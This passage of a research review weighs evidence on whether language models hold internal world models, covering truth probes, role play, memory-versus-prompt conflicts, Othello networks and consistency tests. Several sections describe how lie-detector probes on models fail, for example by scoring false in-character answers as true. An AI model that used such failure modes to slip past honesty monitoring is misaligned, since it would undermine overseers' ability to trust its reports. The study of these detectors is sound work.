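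The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only a few conversations. They measured activity after the answer was already in the prompt, so they could not show that this activity determines which answer the model gives. In a separate experiment, they changed the activity just before the answer in a way that normally makes the model more likely to say yes. The change made the model less likely to say yes after the chakra conversation, but it worked roughly as usual after the consciousness conversation.

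### Truth, or what fits the role

These results are a problem for anyone hoping to find one fixed "truth" signal inside a model. A probe that read such a signal could warn users when a model gave an answer it represented as false. But after the chakra conversation, the probe would have labeled the false answers true and the true ones false. The reversals also complicate the evidence that models represent information their answers leave out, since much of that evidence comes from probes.

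But the probe may have measured which answer fits the role the model is playing, rather than which answer is true. These are normally the same when the model plays a helpful assistant, but not when it plays a character who claims to be a god and has views on chakras. Lampinen and colleagues favour role play over a change in the model's beliefs as the explanation, partly because the signal could reverse so quickly. Training on opposite-day prompts taught the new probe to ignore one kind of mismatch between truth and role, but other kinds could still mislead it.

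Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this more directly. They had three models, including Gemma 3 27B, answer questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter. They then placed a true answer and a false answer after the same character description and checked which answer each probe scored as more truthful.

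Many earlier probes did badly. One, tested on Llama 3.3 70B, used the model's activity when it answered "Did you lie?" It ranked true answers above false ones 90% of the time when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, but only 33% of the time, which is worse than guessing, when both followed the description of the character.

In another test, the instructions required an answer in square brackets. One answer to "What is 7+6?" was "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and the other was "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. On Llama, all but one of the earlier probes usually scored the wrong answers as more truthful. Those probes had apparently learned to detect whether an answer followed the instructions, or something close to that.

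The researchers also trained their own probe, partly on prompts that demanded wrong answers to simple chemistry questions. When the true and false answers both followed the description of the character, the probe ranked true answers above false ones about 98% of the time on Llama and 90% on Gemma 3 27B. At least for these characters, the models still represented the difference between true and false while playing the role. The probe did worst on fictional worlds, and on Gemma it ranked the wizard's answers correctly only 69% of the time. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the model mixes up information about these worlds with information about the real one because training text describes them in so much detail.

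Two teams studied the same Gemma model with probes trained partly on prompts that called for wrong answers, and one probe reversed while the other kept working. The length of the role play may explain the difference. Von Klinski and colleagues used a one-line description of the character and a single question, and they say longer conversations still need testing. They also scored whole sentences, while Lampinen and colleagues scored a single "Yes" or "No". Running the newer probe on the chakra conversation would help show which difference matters.

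Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also found that role play can leave a truth signal mostly intact. They had models play historical characters and gave them false claims that the characters would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief that a substance called the aether carries light. They measured the models' activity on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also had the model make such a claim and then challenged it, to see whether it would back down. The results for Llama 3.3 70B varied with the kind of training:

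| Training | Rise in score of false claims | Claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 question-and-answer examples in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper training in the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% |
| Narrow harmful training that made the model misbehave broadly | 0.28 | 56% |

The last row concerns false claims about matters such as historical atrocities, so it isn't an exact comparison. Prompting without training convinced a judge that the model was playing the character, but changed the model's truth signal only slightly. With these prompts, false claims that the character would have accepted scored somewhat higher than false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

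These experiments support a modest version of the third view, in which a prompt changes the role the model represents but leaves most of its factual information unchanged. This version is close to the view that a model stores a fact once and uses it unevenly, but adds that the role explains when the model uses the fact. The evidence for the stronger version, in which the context changes how the model represents the facts themselves, comes mainly from the long conversations in Lampinen and colleagues' study. None of these experiments tested ordinary paraphrases, which suggest a different role much less clearly than a description of a flat-earther does.

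### Memory against the prompt

Small changes of phrasing can have a large effect when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. The model could answer from memory (Warsaw) or from the prompt (London). The researchers used five phrasings:

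- "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:"
- "The capital of Poland is"
- "Poland's capital is"
- "I learned that the capital of Poland is"
- "Of course, the capital of Poland is"

Qwen3-14B never preferred the remembered capital with the question-and-answer format, but it did 71% of the time with the plain "The capital of Poland is" and 95% with "Of course". Qwen3-32B preferred it 2% of the time with the question-and-answer format and 95% with "Of course". Someone who tested either model with only one of these phrasings could conclude that it always relies on the prompt or that it almost never does.

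A natural explanation, on the third view, is that the phrasings suggest different situations, and each answer is reasonable in one of them. A statement followed by "Q:" and "A:" looks like a reading exercise, in which the right answer is whatever the passage says. "Of course" usually introduces something everyone knows. On this explanation, the phrasings are not strict paraphrases, because one can be read as a question about the passage and another as a statement about the world. Fouilhé and colleagues did not test this explanation, and say it remains unclear which features of language cause the differences.

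They counted whichever of the two cities had the higher probability, so the 95-point difference doesn't show how far the probabilities moved. The same limitation applies to greedy decoding.

Phrasing had a much smaller effect in the older GPT-2 models, where the largest difference between phrasings was 7 to 16 points. In the Pythia family, the largest difference rose from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest. Larger models may pick up more from the phrasing, which would fit the stronger reversals in the larger Gemma models. But the GPT-2 models rarely gave the remembered answer in these conflicts, which left less room for phrasing to make a difference.

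The difference was 95 points in the post-trained Qwen3-14B and 72 in its base version, though post-training should have reduced the effect if it gave the model one stable character. However, the researchers gave every model plain text to continue, without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the assistant's reply. The prompts may therefore not have brought out the Assistant.

Some of their other results are hard to explain by who appears to be speaking. They added a paragraph about plant cells, which reveals almost nothing about what its writer believes about Poland, wherever it appears. When they put it between the false statement and the question, the share of answers that Pythia-2.8B took from the prompt rose from 29% to 93%. When they put it before the false statement, the share was only 41%. In several Qwen and Ministral models, the same paragraph made answers from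 the prompt less common.

The researchers also changed the false statement to "The capital of Poland is not London". This lowered the share of answers naming the city in the prompt by 42 percentage points in the largest Pythia model but made little difference in the smallest. The smallest model seems to repeat the city it has just read even when the prompt rules it out, which looks more like copying than answering as a different speaker.

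## Fourth view: many partial models of the world instead of one

On the fourth view, a language model has learned real facts about the world but stores them in many pieces that may contradict each other. Such a model might name Canberra as Australia's capital however the question is worded, but still send a school class to Sydney when asked to plan a visit to the national parliament.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, found a pattern like this in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They tested it on the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes (the time it takes half of a radioactive sample to decay). GPT-4o made the same mistakes when they changed the phrasing or language of a question, but it often gave conflicting answers to substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. They conclude that its answers may not reflect "a single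 universal world model".

### Why a repeated mistake is informative

A model that answers correctly in every wording could have one stored fact. It could also have a separate piece of text for each wording, all of them correct, because people who phrase things differently still tend to write what is true. Wrong answers have no such reason to agree. Suppose a model gives a wrong population for a city in each of five wordings, and 20 wrong figures are equally plausible. If each wording drew on an unrelated piece of text, the chance of getting the same wrong figure all five times would be

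(1/20)⁴ = 1 in 160,000

If all five wordings led to the same stored figure, we would expect the repetition. Repetition across languages is even harder to explain by wording.

The calculation assumes that mistakes in the training text are independent, but often they aren't. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) suggests that some persistent errors may come from misconceptions that are common in training data. If English and French writers all copied the same outdated census, their texts would agree on the wrong figure. Shared misconceptions are less of a worry for the half-life of an obscure isotope, because few people have any belief about it. A model might also have no stored half-life and estimate one by the same faulty rule each time, perhaps from similar isotopes, but that rule would still be something the model has learned about isotopes.

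*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that, after allowing for benchmark scores, models that applied concepts more consistently also repeated known mistakes more often. But within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes about it.

### Known numbers that models don't use

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested whether a model's answers to comparison questions match the numbers it gives when asked for them directly. They asked ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to compare things such as rivers, cities and mountains ("Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?"). They worded each comparison six ways and gave the names in both orders. They also asked each model for the relevant numbers, such as the length of each river.

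The models' comparisons often didn't match the numbers they gave, and the models would have done substantially better by comparing those numbers. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but did poorly on the comparisons.

To find out what the models were using instead, the researchers selected pairs so that each of several cues pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. For each cue they calculated

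risk ratio = accuracy when the cue favours the right answer / accuracy when it favours the wrong one

The order of the names had the largest effect. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose, a ratio of almost 2. The ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and about 1.05 to 1.15 for an association between the name and words like "longest". Having the right numbers mattered more in larger models, where the ratio reached about 1.5. In the smallest models, a simple formula based only on order, fame and word association predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did.

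The second view also predicts that a model will have information it doesn't use. The effect of fame is better evidence for the fourth view, because "famous cities are large" is itself a rough model of the world that is right fairly often and competes with the stored populations. The effect of order is evidence for neither view, because it is a response-form effect.

The larger models also chose between the two methods more sensibly. They tended to follow their numbers when the numbers were far apart or fairly accurate, and to use the cues when the numbers were unreliable. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, but their choices still often contradicted their numbers. In many of the chains of reasoning that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

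### Errors on a trivial task

Unlike the river comparison, the task in *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (Hergert, Berend and colleagues, 2025) requires no stored facts. Models answer questions about set membership, such as "Is apple an element of the set {pear, plum, apple, raspberry}?", and the prompt contains all the information they need. The study used 22 sets of four items, in every order, and 2,880 prompt templates written in plain English or Python code. Seven models answered more than 60 million prompts in all.

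The models were right 98.6% of the time on average, but they still gave about 790,000 wrong answers, more than half of them from the smallest model. Small changes to a question could cause an error. Llama-3.3-70B correctly denied that "(Hearts, Clubs, Spades)" contains "East", but got it wrong when the list read "(Hearts, Spades, Clubs)". Most of the models were also more likely to say that a missing item was in the list if it was related to the listed items. Llama-3.1-8B did this for 1.5% of related items and 0.6% of unrelated ones.

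Hergert and colleagues conclude that language models lack a crisp and robust concept of a set. One of their results fits the fourth view well. The same queries tended to fail in both styles of Python prompt, but a different selection failed in English, as if the models had one procedure for code and another for prose.

If the fourth view is right, answers should survive light changes, so the failures after a mere change of order fit it badly. A defender could say that the partial models are smaller than anyone thought, with one for each arrangement of a list. But if they can be as small as the results require, the view is compatible with any result. The second view offers a simpler explanation, which is that language models have a working procedure whose effect is sometimes too weak. Hergert and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which exaggerates small shifts.

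### Othello: one board, many local rules

These studies use a model's answers to infer what it has learned. Board games allow a more direct test, because researchers know the true state of the board at every move and can search for it inside a network. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes two studies of the game Othello as perhaps the most widely cited evidence for world models in language models.

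In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. They gave it only the names of the squares played, such as "C5", with no board or rules, and it had to predict the next one. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they left out every training game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, the error rate rose only to 0.02%, so memorized games can't explain the result.

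They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity. The best probes had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, they edited its activity until the probe's reading of one square changed. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the edits had changed nothing. The edits worked equally well for boards that cannot occur in legal play.

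These probes were fairly complex, so they might have computed the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed most of this doubt. A much simpler probe succeeded when it classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A probe could still get many squares right without tracking captures, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a stricter baseline, an imaginary board on which discs never change colour. The simple probe was right 99% of the time and closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

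*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer network that represented the board in its activity but did not use it to choose moves. Its moves were still legal about 95% of the time.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the eight-layer network works out the board using many small rules tied to particular squares. One rule is that if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule goes wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then correct the mistake. Some neurons respond to arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. Neurons in three of the layers detected about 75% of the 1,036 relevant arrangements almost perfectly. The researchers' best guess is that the network has only a bag of independent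 rules, though they could not rule out that it also has a compact general method.

Readers of that report reasonably objected that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks, and that its general method would be very hard to see if a computer did them all at once. The network has only eight layers, so it can't update a board step by step through 60 moves. Many local rules working in parallel may be close to the best it can do.

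On this account, the network does represent the board, and it uses the bag of rules to compute that representation. The editing experiments support this, since the network's moves changed to fit the edited board. Independent local rules could still fail to cover some positions, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the network's rare illegal moves may come from unusual positions that the rules handle badly.

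Later work mostly supports the claim that the network represents the board internally. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on the game and found that they learned very similar board features. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the original network gives illegal moves a total probability of at most about 7%, even near the end of a game. Simple probes could also detect from its activity whether a move was legal and, if not, which rule it broke. Cao and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses that signal.

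### When the same board gets different answers

The results are much worse for a network trained on championship games. In Othello, two lists of moves that lead to the same position are the closest equivalent of paraphrases, because the same continuations are possible after both. Cao and colleagues summarize a 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and others, in which the championship network accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly illegal games. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

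The two networks had the same design but were trained on different sets of games. There were more than 100 times as many random games as championship games, and the championship games contained only moves that strong players had chosen. Either difference could explain the results.

Even the better network has trouble telling apart boards that differ but allow the same next moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this to the training task. Telling two such boards apart does not immediately help a network predict the next move, so training pushes it to treat them alike. This is a plausible mechanism for the fourth view, since a model would learn the distinctions that help it predict and represent the others less clearly.

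In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested whether a network that has to learn conflicting rules builds separate models. They trained one network on a mix of standard Othello and a version in which captures change fewer discs, so the same list of moves can lead to two different boards. The network did not build two separate models. When the researchers edited its internal representation of the board in one game using a probe trained on the other, the edits worked nearly as well as with the matching probe.

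Where the rules conflicted, a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers tracked which game was being played. Chawla and colleagues adjusted this circuit on lists of moves that fitted both games, then measured the probability the model gave to moves allowed in only one of the games. Standard Othello's share of that probability was 48% before the adjustment, 68% when they pushed the circuit one way, and 1% when they pushed it the other way.

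In another mixture, the games had the same rules but different names for the squares, which is close to translating a text without changing its meaning. The network's representations of the two games matched almost perfectly after a single rotation. A third mixture included a game so different that long lists of moves were almost never legal in both games. When one was, the network followed standard Othello and no longer represented much of the other board. A probe for that board was right only 67% of the time, compared with 99% for the standard one.

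So a network can share what its models have in common and separate only the parts that conflict, which is more organized than the fourth view suggests. This also resembles the third view, since the context determines which rules apply. But Chawla and colleagues studied one small design and mixed only two games at a time, always in equal amounts. A language model learns about a vast number of subjects, many of which rarely appear together in text.

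### Directions without a map, orbits without a law

Separate partial models can be enough for excellent performance on familiar tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on turn-by-turn directions from 12.6 million New York taxi rides, according to *Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), a paper on using these models in economics. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* reports that the network gave nearly perfect directions. But the map the researchers reconstructed from its answers had many streets that don't exist, some connecting distant intersections. When the researchers randomly blocked 1% of the streets, the network's performance collapsed, according to a 2025 *Quanta Magazine* article. A driver with an accurate map could have planned around most of the closures.

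In 2025 Vafa and colleagues asked a similar question about physics. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) explains the background with two astronomers. Johannes Kepler found rules that accurately predict where the planets will appear. Decades later, Isaac Newton found the law behind them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's rules cover orbits, but Newton's law also applies to cannonballs and tides. A network that had learned the law could therefore give consistent answers to very different questions. One that had learned only the shapes of orbits could predict the planets' motions just as well but be useless for anything else.

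The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits seems to have been the second kind. *Large Language Models* reports that the network predicted the planets' movements accurately but showed no understanding of Newtonian physics, and that even advanced reasoning models failed in similar ways. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* cautions that a far larger model might succeed where a small one fails.

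The result shows that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying law. It is weaker evidence that the model's pieces contradict each other, because a narrow rule doesn't have to conflict with other rules. The imaginary streets are closer to a real contradiction, since directions that work on ordinary trips imply a city that could not exist.

### What would tell this view from the others

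If the fourth view is right, a model's answers should stay the same under light rewording but disagree across distant questions that depend on the same fact. On the first two views, even a light rewording can change the answer. On the third, two distant questions from the same apparent speaker should get compatible answers. The attention heads that Yang and colleagues found at work in different styles of prompt don't help test these predictions, because all the prompts in that study asked for the same thing.

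Suppose a model says that one city has 620,000 people and another 560,000, but picks the second as the larger. An experimenter could alter the first city's population as stored in the model and repeat the comparison. If both the stated population and the choice changed, the two answers would depend on the same stored figure. If only the stated population changed, they would depend on different stored information. Lehmann and colleagues, who studied only the models' outputs, propose an experiment of this kind.

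There is already evidence against the prediction of steadiness. GPT-4o repeated its mistakes about cities and isotopes, but when Faghih and colleagues paraphrased SimpleQA questions, the closely related GPT-4.1 had more than one outcome on about 30% of them. Separate pieces therefore can't explain all prompt sensitivity. To test the other prediction, researchers need to decide in advance how to measure the distance between questions, because the prediction can't fail if they call two questions distant only after the answers conflict.

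### Whether people are any more coherent

One reply is that people's knowledge is patchy too. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes people as having several world models and relying on a particular one for each type of decision. Each model is internally consistent but may conflict with the others. An engineer may treat a beam as perfectly rigid in one calculation and as flexible in the next. The forum post *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* contrasted language models with an ideally coherent reasoner, and a commenter objected to its use of people as the example of coherence.

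Some experimental evidence supports this reply. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could make both people and models more or less accurate, even when both versions seemed to need the same world model. If patchy answers proved that a model had no picture of the world, they would prove the same about people. But models' answers could still be patchy in different ways from people's. *Large Language Models* argues that models' failures don't match how people generalize from one task to another, and a taxi driver who knew Manhattan well would not imagine streets connecting its distant corners.

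Much of this evidence comes from models that newer ones have replaced. Lehmann and colleagues' results suggest that contradictions are less common when models are larger and reason before answering, but their largest model had only 32 billion parameters. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which includes GPT-5, shows that stronger models still make stable mistakes. In 61 cases, agents approached a hard task in much the same way on every run, and the scoring program marked the answer wrong in 52 of them. The paper attributes about 70% of those 52 to an agent confidently committing to a wrong answer. However, the agents repeated identical tasks, so the result doesn't show whether their answers to different questions would conflict.

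The newest models are a harder case for the fourth view, because when they failed a task in *Humanity's First Exam*, they usually failed only one of its four versions. Changes to the pictures may explain some of this, but a model with one steady piece of knowledge for each kind of problem should more often fail all four versions or none.

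## Does variation alone count against an internal model?

All four views allow a model's answers to change with the wording of a question. Concluding from such changes that a model has no internal picture of the subject requires also assuming that a model with such a picture would give the same answer to every wording of the question.

### Consistency as a definition

Kunievsky and Evans give this premise its most careful form. They say that a model comprehends what users want if two conditions hold for every pair of prompts:

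- If the prompts have the same purpose, the model gives each possible answer the same probability after both.
- If the prompts have different purposes, the probabilities differ.

The idea comes partly from robotics, where a machine with a world model works out the state of its surroundings from sensor readings and acts on that state rather than on the raw readings. For a chatbot, the prompt corresponds to the readings and the user's purpose to the state. A chatbot with a usable world model should therefore change its answer when the purpose changes, but not when only the phrasing does. Kunievsky and Evans say their conditions cover only this first property of a world model. A model could meet both conditions and still give wrong answers, such as outdated figures for 2023 if it was trained on economic data from 2020.

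Exact equality is too strict, since a model that sometimes wrote "three" and sometimes "3" could fail. In a relaxed version, an evaluator gives each answer a value, such as a number of minutes, and only the values have to match. The researchers split the variance of these values into shares attributed to purpose, wording and repeated runs.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Someone asks a model how long it takes to cook two dishes, with two wordings for each:

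| Dish | Average answer, first wording | Average answer, second wording | Average for the dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roast chicken | 60 minutes | 70 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Beef stew | 150 minutes | 160 minutes | 155 minutes |

Suppose also that repeated answers to any one prompt have a variance of 25. The overall average is 110 minutes, and each dish's average lies 45 minutes from it, so the variance due to purpose is 45² = 2,025. Each wording's average lies 5 minutes from the average for its dish, so the variance due to wording is 5² = 25. The total is 2,025 + 25 + 25 = 2,075, which gives

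purpose = 2,025 / 2,075 = 97.6%

wording = 25 / 2,075 = 1.2%

repeated runs = 25 / 2,075 = 1.2%

These shares depend heavily on which purposes the researcher compares. If the second dish took 70 minutes in one wording and 80 in the other, the variance due to purpose would be only 25, and each share would be a third. Wording would still move every answer by ten minutes, but its share would rise from 1.2% to 33%.

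### What five models did

Kunievsky and Evans tested three of Meta's Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two of Google's Gemma models, with 12 and 27 billion. They used 120 questions that call for a rough estimate, about topics such as transport and personal finance. Each question had 12 versions with different purposes and 10 wordings, and each model answered every prompt 25 times. The researchers produced the wordings by having GPT-4.1 translate each question through other languages and back into English.

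On average across the five models, purpose accounted for 38.5% of the variance, wording for 15.7% and repeated runs for 45.8%. Another of their checks puts the share for wording at about 27%, so the exact figure is uncertain. Single questions varied much more:

| Question | Model | Purpose | Wording | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles crossing a bridge per hour, at various times | Llama 3B | 3% | 4% | 93% |
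| Daily waiting time, in various situations | Llama 70B | 76% | 14% | 9% |
| Hours a city department spends on various activities | Gemma 27B | 16% | 69% | 14% |

When the last question was about coordinating events, some wordings led to answers of around 40 hours a month, others to 60 or 80, and others to well over 100.

The share for purpose was about 20% in the two small Llama models and about 50% in the three larger ones, but the larger models were also more sensitive to wording. The small models' answers changed little with the wording because they changed little with anything except chance. These models could barely distinguish rush hour from the middle of the night. Sensitivity to wording is therefore a poor sign that a model lacks an internal picture, since judging by it would rank the small models above the larger ones. Kunievsky and Evans make the same point and rank the larger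 models higher overall.

They nevertheless attribute the larger models' sensitivity to overfitting, meaning these models learned accidental links between phrasing and answers. They draw a similar conclusion from a test in which models approved or rejected loan applications. For the same applicant, some paraphrases made the 70-billion-parameter Llama model more likely to give one decision than the other, which they compare to "pattern-matching on presentation artifacts". That may be correct, but the three shares can't show it, because a model that assessed every applicant properly and then used the assessment unevenly could produce the same figures.

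Some of the sensitivity may also have been justified, because some paraphrases may have changed the question's meaning. Two annotators judged that 95% and 91% of a sample of paraphrases kept the original purpose. For each question, the researchers had picked the ten most dissimilar paraphrases out of up to 500, which favours any whose meaning has drifted. They argue that drift is unlikely to explain the differences between models, because all five models answered the same prompts. But a model that is better at detecting slight changes of meaning would react more to them, so drift could make the larger models look worse.

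### Passing without a model, failing with one

A lookup table could pass this test. It would need 14,400 entries, one for each prompt (120 × 12 × 10), with the same answer for all ten wordings of each purpose and different answers for different purposes. The table would be perfectly consistent without containing anything that works like a model of bicycles or loans, so consistency alone does not show that a system has an internal model.

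A defender could point out that the table would fail on an eleventh wording. If ten of the words in a question each have four acceptable versions, the question has 4¹⁰ (about a million) wordings, and nobody could store an entry for each variant of every question. So consistency on new wordings is much better evidence than consistency on a fixed list. It shows that something connects the wordings, though that could still be a shallow rule. A program that looked only for the words "Australia" and "capital" would give the same answer to a million wordings. It would also answer "Canberra" to a question about how much capital banks in Australia hold, which is the kind of mistake the second condition is meant to catch.

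Kunievsky and Evans's definition of purpose leaves another gap, because it counts two prompts as having the same purpose if they call for the same spread of answers. In their example, one prompt asks whether a fair coin will land heads and the other asks whether a number drawn from between −1 and 1 is positive, both to be answered 1 for yes or 0 for no. These prompts have the same purpose by that definition, so a model that confused coins with number lines could meet both conditions.

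Consistency is not necessary for an internal model either, because even an experienced cook could fail a consistency test. Suppose the cook takes "Roast chicken, how long?" to come from a professional and says 60 minutes. A long, nervous version of the question seems to come from a beginner, so the cook says 70 minutes to be safe. The cook uses the same knowledge of chickens both times. The perfect predictor in the Moon landing example would fail even more clearly, although it knows everything.

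The cook could reasonably pass because the beginner wants a safe time and the professional an exact one, so the two have different purposes. But if an evaluator may redefine the purposes after seeing the answers, no model can ever fail. If the evaluator fixes them beforehand, as Kunievsky and Evans did, some knowledgeable systems will fail.

Failing the two conditions can still matter a great deal to users. People with the same finances should get the same loan decision however they write, even if writing style predicts who repays. The conditions are a good standard for such decisions, whatever is going on inside the model.

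They also come closer to testing for an internal model when only the state of the world could justify a different answer. In Othello, the rules alone determine which moves are legal, so there is no audience to adapt to. The championship network's conflicting answers about the same board were therefore mistakes. Even so, the network might have represented the board correctly but used that representation inconsistently.

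### How much variation weighs

Variation could still be evidence against an internal model without proving anything. Its strength depends on how much more likely it is if the model only reproduces text than if the model has a shared representation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model of the first kind has an 80% chance of changing its answers on a certain set of reworded questions, and a model of the second kind has a 70% chance because it uses its representation unevenly. Someone who started with even odds should then put the probability of reproduction at

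0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) = 53%

That change is small. Steady answers would not be much more informative. Their probabilities are 20% and 30%, so they would lower the figure to 40%.

Now suppose researchers observe something that had a 10% chance under reproduction and a 60% chance under a shared representation. It might be the same odd mistake in several languages, or a failed answer that comes right when they copy in activity from a successful run. Starting again from even odds, the probability of reproduction falls to

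0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6) = 14%

Weak evidence can add up when the observations are independent. Ten independent observations of the first kind would multiply the odds by (0.8 / 0.7)¹⁰ = 3.8 and raise the probability of reproduction to 79%. But ten more examples of a model contradicting itself are not independent. Once it is clear that a model is sensitive to wording, further examples are likely on either hypothesis, and each adds less than the one before. Finding out which answers change with wording, and in which direction, is more useful.

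The argument depends mostly on the 70% figure. A critic who thinks a model with a shared representation would rarely contradict itself might use 20% instead, and variation would then raise the probability of reproduction from 50% to 80%. One reason to doubt so low a figure is that stronger activity in shared attention heads repaired some failed prompts in the experiments. Another is that people also answer differently when a question is reworded, even though they certainly have internal pictures of the world.

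### People who change their answers

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths:

| Wording | Certain outcome | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved: chosen by 72% | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are: chosen by 28% |
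| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die: chosen by 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do: chosen by 78% |

The two certain outcomes are the same, because saving 200 of the 600 means 400 die. The two gambles are also the same. Tversky and Kahneman found this reversal among university faculty and physicians too.

Their explanation assumes a stable way of valuing outcomes. People see an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further life gained or lost matters less than the one before. For illustration, let saving x lives have a value of √x, and losing x lives a value of −√x. In the first wording, the certain outcome is worth √200 = 14.1 and the gamble is worth 1/3 × √600 = 8.2. In the second, the certain outcome is worth −√400 = −20 and the gamble −2/3 × √600 = −16.3. The same rule favours certainty in the first case and the gamble in the second,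 because the wording has moved the reference point. (Their full theory also gives more weight to losses and adjusts the probabilities.)

In another of their problems, people failed to use information they had in front of them. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices at once. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected amount to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined figures to another 86 people, all of them chose the better pair.

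The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that most people have no ready-made opinion on most issues. They have a mixture of considerations, some conflicting, and when surveyed they assemble an answer from the ones that come to mind. The wording of a question affects which ones do.

Suppose someone has six considerations in favour of a new road and four against, and answers according to whichever comes to mind first. If asked twice in the same words, this person would give conflicting answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though the ten considerations hadn't changed. The person has many relevant thoughts but no single stance, which is closer to the fourth view (many partial models) than to the second (one stored representation).

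### Where the comparison with people fails

The human evidence refutes the general rule that anything whose answers vary with the wording lacks an internal model. It does much less to show that language models have one. We have a great deal of other evidence that people have internal models, since they find their way home and plan for next year. Using the same 80% and 70% as before, someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the students only reproduced text should raise that to just 1.1% after seeing them contradict themselves. People disagree about what the starting probability should be for language models.

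The disease problem also asks for a preference, and neither program is the correct choice. Australia's capital is a matter of fact, and someone who knows it well is unlikely to say "Sydney" because the question's word order changed. Framing effects in people are therefore weak evidence that a model can know a simple fact well and still change its answer when the question is reworded.

Another difference is that each student in the disease experiment answered only one version, while researchers can give the same model both wordings in separate conversations, so that the first answer can't influence the second. If the two groups of students were alike, at least half would have chosen the certain outcome in the first wording and the gamble in the second if given both (72% − 22% = 50%), but the experiment didn't observe anyone switching. Testing one model on both wordings therefore gives more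 direct evidence of inconsistency than comparing two groups of people. Researchers have separately studied whether wording pushes models in the same directions as people, using biases known from surveys.

### What a belief would require

Philosophers who ask whether models have beliefs also require consistency, but they look for it inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider an internal pattern that marks statements as true or false, and propose four standards for calling it belief-like:

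- *Accuracy*: the marks are mostly right on matters where the model should know the truth.
- *Coherence*: the marks fit together logically, and a statement keeps its mark when someone rephrases it.
- *Uniformity*: researchers can read the marks in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the marks when it produces its output.

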